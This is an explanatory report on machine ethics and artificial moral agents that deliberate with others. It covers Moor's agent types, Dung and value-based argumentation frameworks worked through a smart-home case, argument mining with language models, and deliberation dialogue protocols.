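# Artificial moral agents that deliberate with others

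## What an artificial moral agent is, and why it would need to deliberate with others

An artificial moral agent is a machine, such as a robot or a piece of software, that takes moral considerations into account when choosing what to do. The term does not imply that the machine is conscious or responsible for what it does. Machine ethics is the field that tries to build such machines. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine Ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) defines it as the study of how autonomous systems can behave ethically.

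Most artificial moral agents are designed to decide alone by taking in the facts, applying a principle and acting. A smaller body of work describes machines that deliberate with others. Such a machine receives moral arguments from people or other machines, weighs and answers them, and may change its decision as a result. The case for this approach rests largely on what goes wrong when a machine decides alone.

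### Implicit and explicit agents

The field still uses the philosopher James Moor's distinctions between four kinds of ethical agent. In his 2009 magazine essay *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the weakest kind is the "ethical impact agent", which is any machine whose actions do good or harm, even a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has moral considerations built into its design. For example, a cash machine must pay out the right amount and often limits daily withdrawals, and a cockpit alarm warns pilots when the ground is near. An explicit ethical agent identifies and processes ethical information about a variety of situations and works out what to do in each. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor thinks that robot ethics should aim at explicit agents and can leave the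 question of full ones open.

Moor says that an explicit agent acts from ethics and not merely according to ethics. But Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may in some cases be only a matter of degree.

The distinction matters here because it determines whether an argument can change what the agent does. A customer at a cash machine may have an excellent reason for exceeding the daily limit, but it makes no difference because the program stores the limit as a number, without any grounds that anyone could dispute. An explicit agent interprets general principles to fit the situation and looks for a resolution when two of them conflict, so a good reason can affect its decision.

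Language models, which learn patterns from very large amounts of text, fit this scheme awkwardly. In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) points out that older criteria for artificial moral agents presumed transparent machines that run on written rules, and a language model has no such rules to inspect. Brophy proposes judging these systems by whether their behaviour reliably approximates that of a human moral agent, which includes responding to morally relevant factors, staying open to revision and giving explanations that satisfy the people concerned. He assumes that they only simulate moral agency. On the thin definition above, though, a language model can be an artificial moral agent without containing any written rules.

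### One machine, one theory

The most common design gives one machine one moral theory. Tolmeijer et al. (2020) classified the published proposals in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* and found that about half drew on a single type of theory, mostly deontological (the machine follows rules or duties) or consequentialist (it picks the action with the best outcome). About a quarter combined two or more types, and a little under 10% left the choice of theory to whoever deploys the system. Since then, designers have turned to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and penalties. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) observe in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that this trend has sidelined the philosophical literature. Learning from rewards changes how a machine acquires its morality, but does not by itself give it another party to deliberate with.

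An early program called Jeremy, named after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, shows the single-theory design in its simplest form. Rautenbach and Keet (2020) explain in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* that the program asks its user which actions are available and, for each action, roughly how much pleasure each person stands to gain and how likely that is. It turns the answers into numbers and returns the action with the greatest net pleasure. The user can correct a number, but the program gives her no way to object that pleasure is the wrong thing to count.

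Moral theories disagree about ordinary cases as well as exotic ones. Rautenbach and Keet imagine a kitchen robot whose obese and unhappy owner asks for another batch of chocolate muffins. An egoist robot, which serves its owner's satisfaction, bakes them, while a utilitarian robot refuses because they would harm public health. In their version of the trolley problem, an automatic rail system can divert a runaway train from five people onto one worker. Utilitarianism recommends diverting the train, and so does egoism on behalf of the rail company, since one death would bring less damaging publicity than five. Divine command theory and Kantian ethics both forbid it. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) reports that philosophers agree little on which theory a machine should implement.

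Several designs try to manage the disagreement between theories inside the machine. Rautenbach and Keet store theories in a common format so that the machine can switch between them. Some hybrids follow rules until the rules conflict and then maximise utility, though Tolmeijer et al. note that the back-up theory may then recommend something that conflicts with the main one. The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a kind of vote among theories that takes into account the user's credence in each, meaning how strongly she believes it is correct. All of these designs help with the conflict, but a person still has to choose which theories to include and how to rank or weight them.

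Someone must also decide whose morality the machine follows. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) lists the candidates: regulators, who determine what is legal; manufacturers, who worry about liability and their image; and owners, users and bystanders, who have to live with the machine. Liao and colleagues argue that if any one of them has sole authority, the machine will favour that party and underplay the interests of the rest. A company could build a device that reports every offence its owner commits, for example, but few people would buy it. One person's views can also conflict. As pedestrians, people would like a car to hit a wall and kill its single passenger rather than kill several people on foot, but they would not buy that car themselves.

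This second difficulty would remain even with better moral philosophy, because two parties may accept the same theory and still rank privacy and legality differently. It would also remain if the machine were competent. Moor remarks that a robot might be perfectly able to decide what a woman should eat next, but she would still be justified in wanting to decide for herself.

### The house that smells smoke

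*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) gives an example that combines the difficulties. A family lives in a smart home with internal cameras and a system that checks the air for carbon monoxide and other dangers. The system detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room, and possession is illegal where the family lives. The system could take no action, alert only the parents, or alert both the parents and the police.

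The parties disagree about whom the house should tell. The parents consider smoking marijuana bad behaviour that they should hear about, and once they know, they don't want the house to report it to the police. The manufacturer wants to do good to its customers, protect their privacy and obey the law, so it opposes reporting them to the police unless the law requires it. Under the law, a minor who smokes marijuana behaves illegally, and illegal behaviour is a matter for the police. The teenager argues that if the smoking serves a medical purpose, nobody should infer that it is illegal.

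In their retelling, Rautenbach and Keet add the option of speaking to the teenager. This small change shows that whoever lists the options has already made a moral decision.

### Obeying, voting, bargaining, deliberating

The house could simply obey one party. This is quick and predictable, and it runs straight into the objection about sole authority.

The agent could hold a vote. If the family, the manufacturer and the law each get one vote on whether to call the police, the answer is no, by two to one. But the manufacturer voted no on the condition that the law doesn't require a report. If the law does require one, the manufacturer's vote becomes a yes and the majority flips. A yes-or-no ballot can't record that condition. Voting is a form of aggregation, which means combining several judgments into one by a fixed rule, without any exchange of reasons. Liao and colleagues reject majority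 rule for their own system, and hold that it is not enough for each party to say yes or no.

The parties could also bargain. The family might accept a log that the police can obtain with a warrant, in return for a guarantee that the house never calls the police unprompted. Each side can agree to such a deal without thinking it right. The terms depend on what each side can offer or withhold, so the teenager, who has very little to offer or withhold, is at a disadvantage.

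The teenager does have an argument, and arguments count in deliberation. Deliberation is an exchange of reasons about what to do, in which the parties may change their view because of a reason given. The teenager's argument depends on whether the smoking was medical, not on how many people support it. Medical use would remove a step in the legal case for calling the police, but in the story the sensors show that the smoking was recreational, so the argument fails. Deliberation may also leave a disagreement unresolved. Liao and colleagues concede that their method can leave two or more courses of action equally justified, and the house must still do something.

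In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe list deliberation as one of six main types of dialogue, which differ in purpose and in the situation that starts them. The examples in the last column apply their types to the smart home.

| Type of dialogue | Starts from | Aims at | In the smart home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | One party knows what another does not | Passing the information on | The parents ask what the air sensor registered |
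| Inquiry | A question that nobody can yet answer | Proof or disproof | Everyone tries to establish whether the smoke was marijuana at all |
| Persuasion | A conflict of opinion | Resolving or clarifying the issue | The teenager argues that medical use is not illegal |
| Negotiation | A conflict of interests | A settlement that each side can live with | The family and the manufacturer trade a log for a guarantee |
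| Deliberation | An open practical choice | A decision on what to do | All of them ask what the house should do tonight |
| Eristic | A personal conflict | Bringing the grievance into the open | The parents and the teenager shout at each other |

In Walton and Krabbe's scheme, deliberation begins with a problem that the parties share, and none of them needs to start with a thesis to defend. It ends in a choice of action, whereas an inquiry ends in a finding. Real conversations shift from one type of dialogue to another, and moral disputes do so more than most because the parties usually already have opinions. Deciding what the house should do will involve some questions about the sensor and a lot of persuasion. Both are part of the deliberation as long as they bear on the decision and a good enough reason could still change it.

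### Three senses of taking part

To say that a machine takes part in a deliberation can mean several things, some much more demanding than others.

In the least demanding sense of deliberating with others, the machine only passes messages between people. The house forwards the teenager's claim about medical use to the parents and brings back their reply. It may affect the outcome by leaving something out, but nothing it does depends on whether the claim is any good.

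A machine that evaluates goes further by working out which of the parties' arguments stand up against the others and acting on the result. The house in the 2019 paper is meant to work this way. It takes arguments from the parties' rules, uses a ranking of values to help decide between them, and determines whether to call the police based on the arguments that survive. A new argument can change the result, but not the standards of evaluation, which are set by the designers or the certifying authority.

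The most demanding sense is revision, in which the machine starts with its own view about the case, or about what matters in it, and changes that view because of a reason somebody gives. Suppose the house starts with the view that the police should know, hears the parents out, and ends up telling only the parents. This counts as revision only if the house would have kept its view had the parents given a poor reason or merely announced their conclusion. A machine that gives way in those cases too is conforming. Retraining does not count as revision either, since a developer who adjusts a model's behaviour changes its view without offering it a reason.

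Revision is correspondingly hard to establish, especially for language models. Brophy notes that a model often constructs its explanation after the decision, and that the explanation may not reflect how the model reached that decision. A model's statement that an argument convinced it is therefore weak evidence that the argument did. Experiments that vary only the reason given in an exchange provide better evidence. They do not settle whether a machine that passes has understood anything, which is a separate philosophical dispute.

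### What the machine borrows from three fields

Machine ethics supplies the duties, values and principles that the arguments are about. *Computational Machine Ethics*, by Zhong, Song and colleagues, describes the field as the integration of moral philosophy into an agent's decision-making. A system can have plenty of this moral content, as the Jeremy program does, and still have no way to take an objection into account.

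The methods for deliberation come from research on multi-agent systems, in which several programs act and communicate in a shared environment. Researchers study how agents coordinate, what messages they can send and what rules govern the exchange. Little of this is moral in itself, and a protocol for disputes about privacy could also be used to negotiate a price. In the 2019 paper, Liao and colleagues criticize existing designs for social agents because they consider only other agents' goals or utilities. They call their own agent social in a stronger sense because it also considers the norms and arguments that others use to reach their decisions.

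Argumentation theory addresses which argument should prevail once the parties have exchanged them. Classical logic is poorly suited to this because anything follows from two contradictory premises, and the parents and the law contradict each other on whether the house should call the police. Formal argumentation keeps both arguments, records that they conflict, and identifies which sets of arguments a reasonable party could accept together.

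## How moral arguments are represented and evaluated

Formal argumentation treats a dispute as a graph in which the nodes are arguments and the arrows are attacks. The standard definition of such a graph, called an argumentation framework, comes from Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). A framework is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and attacks is a set of ordered pairs (x, y) of arguments from AR, each meaning that x attacks y. Dung ignores what the arguments are about, so whether a reasoner can accept one depends only on which arguments attack which.

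### Which arguments can stand together

In Dung's opening example, two people whose countries are at war, X and Y, argue about whose government is blocking negotiations. X blames Y's government because it does not recognise X's (argument 1). Y replies that X's government doesn't recognise Y's either, so it is equally to blame (argument 2). These two arguments attack each other. X then adds that Y's government is a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognise it (argument 3). Argument 3 attacks argument 2, and nothing attacks argument 3.

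A set of arguments is conflict-free if no argument in the set attacks another in the set. A set defends an argument if, for each attacker of that argument, the set contains an argument that attacks it. In the example, {3} defends argument 1 because argument 3 attacks argument 2, the only attacker of argument 1. Dung builds the other standards from these two ideas.

| Kind of set | Definition | With all three arguments | Without argument 3 |
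|---|---|---|---|
| Admissible | Conflict-free, and defends all its members | { }, {1}, {3}, {1, 3} | { }, {1}, {2} |
| Complete | Admissible, and contains every argument it defends | {1, 3} | { }, {1}, {2} |
| Grounded | The smallest complete set | {1, 3} | { } |
| Preferred | Admissible, and not part of any larger admissible set | {1, 3} | {1} and {2} |

Complete, grounded and preferred sets are types of extension, a set of arguments that a reasoner can accept together under a stated standard. To find the grounded extension, a program starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds whatever they defend, and repeats until there is nothing to add. With all three arguments, it starts with argument 3 and then adds argument 1. Without argument 3, every argument is attacked, so a cautious reasoner accepts nothing. The two preferred extensions show that each speaker has a defensible position,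 but they give no reason to choose one over the other, which is a problem for a machine that has to act.

### Three ways to attack an argument

Dung's arrows show that one argument attacks another, but not why. Designers who build arguments from premises and rules usually distinguish three kinds of attack, and all three occur in the smart-home case from the 2019 paper by Liao and colleagues. The legal argument in that case has an observation (a minor is smoking marijuana), a rule (this counts as illegal behaviour) and a conclusion (the house should alert the police).

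A rebutting attack is an argument for the opposite conclusion. The parents argue that the house should not alert the police, so their argument and the legal one rebut each other.

An undermining attack targets a premise. The teenager's argument assumes that the smoking is for a medical purpose, and the sensors contradict this.

An undercutting attack targets the step from premise to conclusion. The teenager's point about medical use is an undercutting attack because he neither denies smoking marijuana nor argues that it is legal. The legal argument does not counter his point, so the attack is one-way. A successful undercut defeats an argument without anyone having to show that another consideration is more important.

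### Values and audiences

Rebuttals are harder to settle, because both arguments may be sound. Bench-Capon (2003), in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, gives the example of a debate in which one side wants to raise taxes to promote equality and the other wants to lower them to promote enterprise. Both sides agree that the policies would have these effects and that equality and enterprise are good, but they disagree about which is more important.

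Bench-Capon adds three things to Dung's pair of a set of arguments and an attack relation: a set of values, a function that assigns each argument the value it promotes, and a set of audiences, each with its own ranking of the values. Argument A defeats argument B for an audience if A attacks B and the audience does not rank B's value above A's. To find out which arguments an audience accepts, a program deletes the attacks that fail for that audience and applies Dung's definitions to the arguments and remaining attacks.

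His main example is a moral case from the legal literature. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. He enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out, and uses some of hers. Four arguments bear on what he did:

- Necessity (value: life): Hal was justified, because a person may use someone else's property to save their own life.
- Ownership (value: property): it is wrong to infringe another person's property rights. This attacks the necessity argument.
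- Compensation (value: property): if Hal pays Carla back, he has not infringed her rights. This attacks the ownership argument.
- Poverty (value: life): Hal could have taken the insulin even if he were too poor to pay, since no one should die because they are poor, so he owes nothing. This attacks the compensation argument.

For an audience that ranks life above property, the poverty argument defeats the compensation argument, so the ownership argument survives. Its attack on the necessity argument still fails, because life ranks higher. For an audience that ranks property above life, the compensation argument survives and defeats the ownership argument. Both audiences conclude that Hal was justified in taking the insulin, but only the second insists that he pay for it.

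Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, and subjectively acceptable if only some do. The necessity argument is objectively acceptable here. It would fail in Dung's original framework, which has no values, because the poverty argument would defeat the compensation argument and leave the ownership argument unopposed.

Both audiences consider the same arguments and attacks and apply the same definition of defeat, so neither has made an error of logic. Bench-Capon proves that each ranking yields exactly one preferred extension if the graph contains no loop of attacks among arguments that all share one value. Any difference in what two audiences accept then comes from their rankings.

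In *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2021) draw on the philosopher John Searle to explain why logic and evidence cannot settle how values should be ranked. Beliefs have to fit the one world that exists, but decisions aim to make the world fit what people want, and people can reasonably want different futures. People don't have this freedom about facts, so Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience must rank highest. If someone objects that Hal put Carla's life in danger, the fact that she had plenty of insulin defeats the objection however the audience ranks its other values.

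The framework leaves open whether some rankings are better than others. A moral realist, who believes that there are moral facts, could say that one of the audiences is wrong about the relative importance of life and property. The framework shows only that the mistake would not be in how that audience reasoned from its ranking.

### A template for arguments about what to do

Bench-Capon's framework takes the link between an argument and its value as given. Atkinson and Bench-Capon supply the link with an argument scheme, a template for a common type of reasoning together with critical questions that test it. Their scheme for practical reasoning has five parts: in certain circumstances, an agent should perform an action to bring about new circumstances, which achieve a goal that promotes a value.

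An argument scheme for choosing actions can name the value an action promotes as well as its goal. For example, if a teenager is smoking in his room, a smart home could use the scheme to argue that it should alert his parents so that they know about it and can talk to him, which promotes responsibility. Walton's earlier schemes included the goal but not the value, so they could not show which of two ways to reach the same goal was better. When the scheme includes values, the two ways can differ in what else they promote or harm.

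There are seventeen critical questions. The examples in the last column apply them to the smart home.

| Subject | Critical questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of the steps | Are the circumstances as described? Would the action have the stated consequences? Would these achieve the goal? Would the goal promote the value? | The smoke may come from incense |
| Alternatives | Is there another way to bring about the same consequences? The same goal? The same value? | The house could speak to the teenager first |
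| Side effects | Would the action harm the same value? Would it harm another value? Would it promote another value? Would it rule out an action that promotes another value? | An alert reduces the teenager's privacy |
| Possibility | Are the circumstances possible? The action? The consequences? The goal? | The parents may be out of reach |
| Legitimacy | Is the value a legitimate one? | The manufacturer's public image may not deserve any weight |
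| Other agents | Could someone else's action lead to a different result? | A parent may decide to call the police |

An unfavourable answer to a question provides an argument that someone can add to the graph. For example, the point about the incense undermines a premise, and the proposal to speak to the teenager before doing anything else supports a rival action. The question about other agents leads to a larger theory of joint action, in which the result depends on what everyone does at the same time.

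### The smart home, worked through

Liao and colleagues label each of the parties' norms with the values behind it. They construct five arguments from these norms, the teenager's objection and the sensor readings.

| Argument | Source | Content | Values | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Parents | Smoking marijuana is bad behaviour, the house should alert parents to bad behaviour, and once they know, it should not alert the police | Health, responsibility, autonomy | B |
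| B | Law | A minor who smokes marijuana behaves illegally, and the house should alert the police to illegal behaviour | Health, legality | A, C |
| C | Manufacturer | The house should do good to its customers, so it should not report them unless the law requires it | Good to customers, privacy | B |
| D | Teenager | If the purpose is medical, illegality does not follow | None | B |
| E | Sensors | The purpose is recreational | None | D |

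Nothing attacks E, so E is accepted and D, which it attacks, is rejected. The remaining conflict is between B and the pair A and C, which attack each other. This gives two preferred extensions, {B, E} and {A, C, E}. The house calls the police under the first but not the second. The grounded extension contains only E, which establishes that the smoking is recreational but not what the house should do about it.

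Liao and colleagues use values to choose between the two preferred extensions. They assume that legality ranks highest, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to customers, and health. The arguments in {B, E} promote legality and health. Those in {A, C, E} promote every value except legality.

The value order ranks single values, but the house has to compare sets of them. It therefore needs a lifting rule, which turns a ranking of values into a ranking of sets. The paper considers two:

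- Democratic: set X is at least as good as set Y if, for every value in Y, X contains a value that ranks at least as high.
- Elitist: set X is at least as good as set Y if Y contains some value such that every value in X ranks at least as high as it.

When the values are ranked in a single order from best to worst, as they are here, the democratic rule compares only the highest value in each set, and the elitist rule compares only the lowest. Under the democratic rule, {B, E} wins because it contains legality, which ranks above every value in the other set, so the house calls the police. Under the elitist rule, the sets tie because both contain health, the lowest value, so the house reaches no decision. The parties' arguments and values are the same under both rules, so whether the house calls the police depends on a technical choice that none of them is likely to have considered.

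The labels on the norms also affect the decision. If the parents had objected to marijuana only on grounds of responsibility, not health, the elitist rule would favour {A, C, E}, since the lowest value in that set would be doing good to customers, which ranks above health. The house would then not involve the police, because the parents had given one fewer reason.

The outcome also depends on when the house applies the values. Liao and colleagues compute the extensions and then compare them, while Bench-Capon deletes failed attacks before computing them. If the house followed Bench-Capon's order and kept the elitist rule, it would rank the manufacturer's argument C above the legal argument B, whose lowest value is health. B's attack on C would fail, C would defeat B, and the house would not call the police. Under the democratic rule, the house calls the police in all three versions.

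The house can also use the graph to explain its decision. If it calls the police, it can say that D was rejected because the smoking was recreational. It can add that A and C were rejected because B was accepted, but this is circular, since B was accepted only because A and C were rejected. The real reason is the value order together with the lifting rule. Liao and colleagues therefore include the comparison of values in the explanation, and recommend also showing people the rejected alternative.

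### Does the value order already contain the moral answer?

One objection is that the argumentation makes little difference, because whoever ranked legality first had already decided to call the police. This is largely correct for the conflict between the parents and the law, since the arguments contribute only a list of values for each side once the process reaches this stage. There are 720 ways to rank six values without ties. Under the democratic rule, the house calls the police in the 120 rankings with legality at the top and doesn't call in 480, while the 120 with health at the top produce a tie. Under the elitist rule, it calls the police in 480 rankings and doesn't call in 120, and the other 120 produce a tie.

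The value ranking doesn't always change the outcome. If the sensors had shown that the smoking was medical, argument E would disappear, the teenager's argument D would stand, and B would fall. The only preferred extension would be {A, C, D}, and the house would not call the police under any of the 720 rankings. Similarly, both audiences in Hal's case agree that he could take the insulin. The ranking decides what is left after the parties have tested each other's facts and inferences. How much is left varies from case to case, and in the smart home it is the main moral question.

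Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the ranking. They leave it to certification authorities, or to users where the system is not critical, and suggest that the parties may need another layer of argument to settle it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon go further, treating the search for a ranking that everyone can accept as one purpose of deliberation. In persuasion, the person being persuaded determines the ranking, but in deliberation nobody has that authority.

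This would answer the critic, but the house in the 2019 paper has no such layer. The parents can argue that the police should stay out of it, but they can't argue that responsibility matters more than legality when the offence is minor. The ranking also ignores how serious an offence is. With legality at the top, the house would weigh a teenager's joint and a violent crime in the same way if the law required it to report both. People who generally rank legality highly might well make exceptions, which a fixed order of values can't record.

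### From ordinary language to a graph

Dung-style methods assume that someone has already written down the arguments and the attacks between them. *AMELIA* (2025), which presents a family of language models for argumentation tasks, identifies this as a key limitation. Experts can do this by hand for a small system, but extracting arguments automatically from large amounts of text remains an open problem. Liao and colleagues propose that manufacturers and users write a document setting out their norms, but concede that nobody yet knows what form it should take.

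Argument schemes are one way to analyse moral arguments, because they show a reader which parts to look for. In the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2024), Elfia Bezou-Vrakatseli describes using schemes to label debates on ethical questions. She merged two existing classifications and added new schemes for ethical reasoning. The labelled debates can be used to train programs that find arguments in text.

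Such programs perform argument mining. *ArgBench* (2026), a collection of tests for language models, sets out the usual steps. A program first divides the text into units that play a part in an argument, then classifies each one, for instance as a claim or a premise. Next it identifies which units are related and labels each relation, often as support or attack. Suppose a parent tells the house, "He's sixteen, we'll deal with it." The program would have to find two units, identify the boy's age as a reason for leaving the matter to the parents, and label the remark as an attack on an argument the parent hasn't mentioned, the case for calling the police.

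Language models can now attempt all of these steps without special training, but their accuracy depends heavily on the model and the material. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) reports that a model listed as oss120b correctly classified 92.5% to 92.8% of 2,000 arguments from Debatepedia, an online collection of debates. A much smaller model scored 41.1% on texts about abortion. The wording of the prompt also matters. Another model, listed as ds70b, scored 85.9% on arguments from the iDebate site with one prompt and 76.7% with another. None of these models is among the strongest available in 2026, so the scores are not an upper limit.

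Accuracy on single arguments doesn't guarantee an accurate graph. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) lists failures that earlier evaluations found even in leading models, including difficulty with implicit criticism and a tendency to match arguments to the wrong claims. The parent's remark about the boy's age is an implicit criticism. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) describes a system that builds complete graphs, but the passages it picks out overlap little with those human annotators marked. The low overlap may reflect the annotators' strict criteria more than any failure by the system to understand the arguments.

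*Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) tested how well models detect relations between arguments in the European Parliament, using 481 pairs of arguments that three people with expertise in EU politics had labelled as attack, support or neither. Large reasoning models without special training did better on new data than smaller models that had it. The method lets a speech attack or support only earlier speeches. This is sensible for a transcript, but in a Dung graph nothing could attack the last argument in the debate, the parents and the law could not attack each other, and the result would depend on who spoke last.

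*LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) compares two ways of extracting relations between arguments. One uses only a language model's answer, and the other also uses the model's probabilities for the possible answers. The paper treats attacks between arguments by the same person, and support between arguments by different people, as signs of error. With prompting alone, 17.75% of attacks and 14.93% of support relations showed the corresponding sign. Using the probabilities reduced these figures to 7.17% and 1.08%. These signs are reasonable for the debates in the paper but less reliable in deliberation, where a person who changes her mind argues against her own earlier position, and a person who concedes a point supports someone else's. A system tuned to avoid both patterns could miss these changes of mind and concessions, which show that deliberation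 is working.

Five arguments make ten pairs. If a program labelled each pair correctly 92.8% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole graph right a little less than half the time. Only some mistakes would change the decision. For example, if the program failed to label the sensor reading E as attacking the teenager's claim about medical use, D would be accepted and B rejected. The house would then not involve the police under any ranking of the values.

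## How agents exchange arguments in a dialogue

An argumentation framework shows which arguments can be accepted together once someone has collected them all. In practice, each party holds only some of them. The teenager knows why he was smoking, the manufacturer knows what the law requires, and perhaps neither knows what the sensors registered. Agents that reason together therefore need a dialogue protocol, which is a set of rules for who may say what and when, and for how the dialogue ends.

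### The parts of a protocol

Hitchcock, McBurney and Parsons (2001), in *A Framework for Deliberation Dialogues*, treat a dialogue as a game in which every utterance is a move. They divide the rules of such a game into five kinds:

- Commencement rules determine how a dialogue starts.
- Locution rules list the moves that exist.
- Combination rules determine when a participant may make a move, given the moves before it. For example, someone who has asserted a claim may have to retract it before asserting the opposite.
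- Commitment rules determine what a participant takes on by making a move.
- Termination rules determine how a dialogue ends.

The protocol for deliberation has nine moves. Participants can open a dialogue on a question, join it, and leave it. They can also propose something, assert it, state a preference between two actions, ask for a justification, retract an earlier move, and call on everyone to accept an action.

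Each participant has a public commitment store, a list of the claims she has asserted and the preferences she has stated. If someone asks her to justify an entry, she must either retract it or try to persuade the questioner. Proposals don't go into the store, so a participant can suggest an odd idea without having to defend it. Hitchcock and colleagues think that real deliberations often benefit from such ideas. They let a participant state a preference between two actions only after someone has evaluated both by some criterion, so the others have something to dispute.

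Agents use the moves to carry out the eight stages of a deliberation dialogue. *The eightfold way of deliberation dialogue* (McBurney, Hitchcock and Parsons, 2007) sets out the full version of the model. The last column applies the stages to the smart home.

| Stage | What the participants do | In the smart home |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Raise a question and join the dialogue | What should the house do about the smoke? |
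| Inform | Share facts, goals, constraints and the perspectives from which to judge proposals | The house reports the sensor reading, and the manufacturer explains the law |
| Propose | Suggest actions | Alert the parents, or alert the police as well |
| Consider | Comment on the proposals from different perspectives | Calling the police is lawful but hard on the family |
| Revise | Change the proposals, the goals or the question itself | Speak to the teenager first |
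| Recommend | Put one action to the group for acceptance | The parents ask everyone to accept an alert to them alone |
| Confirm | Accept the action a second time, as the group's decision | Each party repeats its acceptance |
| Close | Leave the dialogue | The house acts |

Participants must share some information before they propose anything, and somebody must make a proposal before anyone can comment on, revise or recommend one. Participants can confirm only after a recommendation, and the dialogue closes once everyone has confirmed. Within these rules, they can move between stages as often as they like. The protocol requires unanimity, so a single participant can block an action by staying silent when asked to accept it. Hitchcock and colleagues chose this rule for simplicity and mention majority voting as an alternative.

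The revision stage comes from the philosopher Harald Wohlrapp, who observed that people often respond to an objection by improving the proposal. If someone objects that greedy relatives could abuse a law permitting euthanasia, its supporters can amend it to require that the patient be of sound mind and consent in advance. The graphs in the previous section don't allow such revisions, because their arguments and options are fixed beforehand. Under this protocol, the teenager himself could suggest that the house speak to him first.

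A protocol usually permits several moves at any point, so an agent needs a strategy to choose among them. Hitchcock and colleagues list the routines a software agent would need for this, such as routines for recognising that a decision is necessary and for revising proposals, but they don't specify how the routines would work.

### Two agents with a shared goal and different values

Black and Atkinson's *Agreeing what to do* provides both a protocol and a strategy for two agents that share a goal but rank values differently. Each argument consists of an action, the goal, a value, and a sign that shows whether the action promotes or demotes the value. If the action demotes the value, the argument is against the action.

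An argument against an action attacks every argument for that action. This attack is one-way and, under Bench-Capon's rule, fails only if the agent ranks the attacked argument's value higher. Arguments for different actions attack each other. So do arguments for the same action that appeal to different values, because agents can agree on what to do but disagree about why. These mutual attacks succeed only if the agent ranks the attacking argument's value higher.

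Each agent evaluates a graph of its own, which contains the arguments it started with and those it has heard. An action is agreeable to an agent if at least one argument for it is acceptable in that agent's graph. The agents take turns, and each makes the first of these moves that is available:

1. Agree to an action that the other agent has proposed, if it is agreeable.
2. Assert an argument for an action that it finds agreeable.
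3. Assert an argument against a proposed action that it does not find agreeable.
4. Move to close the dialogue.

Neither agent may assert an argument that is already on the record. The dialogue succeeds when both agents agree to the same action in consecutive moves, and fails when both move to close.

In Black and Atkinson's example, two agents are choosing a restaurant. Agent 1 ranks a short journey first, followed by its own enjoyment, low cost and agent 2's enjoyment. Agent 2 ranks low cost first, followed by its own enjoyment, agent 1's enjoyment and a short journey. Agent 1 knows that the Italian restaurant is close, cheap and to its taste, and that it would not enjoy the Chinese one. Agent 2 knows that the Chinese restaurant is cheap and to its taste, and that it would not enjoy the Italian one. The dialogue has five moves:

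1. Agent 1 opens the dialogue.
2. Agent 2 asserts that the Chinese restaurant is cheap. This does not persuade agent 1, which ranks its own enjoyment above cost.
3. Agent 1 asserts that the Italian restaurant is cheap. This is new to agent 2, and because it ranks cost above its own enjoyment, the Italian restaurant becomes agreeable.
4. Agent 2 agrees to the Italian restaurant.
5. Agent 1 agrees too.

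Agent 2 first favoured the Chinese restaurant but switched to the Italian one because it was cheap. Agent 2 would not have agreed if agent 1 had said only that the Italian restaurant was close, since it ranks a short journey last. This switch passes the test for revision in the first section of the report, at least for the choice of action. The two agents still agree for different reasons, agent 1 because the restaurant is close and agent 2 because it is cheap.

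Black and Atkinson prove three properties of the system. Every dialogue ends, because the agents have a finite number of arguments and can't repeat them. If a dialogue ends in agreement on an action, both agents find that action agreeable. And if both agents find some action agreeable when the dialogue ends, it ends in agreement. Agents judge an action by the arguments they have heard so far, which may not be all of them.

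Agreement can therefore fail even when the agents hold, between them, the arguments that would produce it. Black and Atkinson's example of this is abstract, but it fits the smart home. Suppose an agent for the parents and an agent for the manufacturer discuss whether the house should keep a log of its sensor readings:

| | Parents' agent | Manufacturer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Value order | Responsibility, privacy, cost, legality | Legality, privacy, cost, responsibility |
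| Arguments for a log | The insurer gives a discount (cost); local law encourages logs (legality) | The teenager would behave better (responsibility) |
| Arguments against | None | The family would lose privacy (privacy) |

The manufacturer's agent opens the dialogue. If the parents' agent mentions the discount, the manufacturer's agent objects, citing privacy, which both rank above cost. Neither agent has an argument for the log that outranks this objection, so both move to close the dialogue. If the parents' agent mentions the law instead, the manufacturer's agent agrees immediately, the parents' agent does too, and the house keeps a log.

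The successful version has a less obvious weakness. The manufacturer's agent never mentions privacy, because the strategy tells an agent to object only to actions it doesn't find agreeable. In this case the parents' agent would accept the log even if it knew of the privacy objection, since it ranks responsibility above privacy. But suppose a log would have no effect on the teenager's behaviour. The dialogue would run as before, and the parents' agent would accept a log it would have rejected if it had heard the objection, even though neither agent had lied. Hitchcock and colleagues would hesitate to call this deliberation, since they classify a dialogue as negotiation to the extent that its participants are unwilling to share information or preferences.

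Some disagreements can't be resolved, whatever moves the agents choose. If two agents each know only one argument, for different actions, and each ranks the value its own argument promotes highest, neither can persuade the other. For future work, Black and Atkinson suggest adding a separate dialogue about preferences, in which each agent might offer to swap the order of its top two values if this would produce an agreement. In the system they built, agents never state or change how they rank their values.

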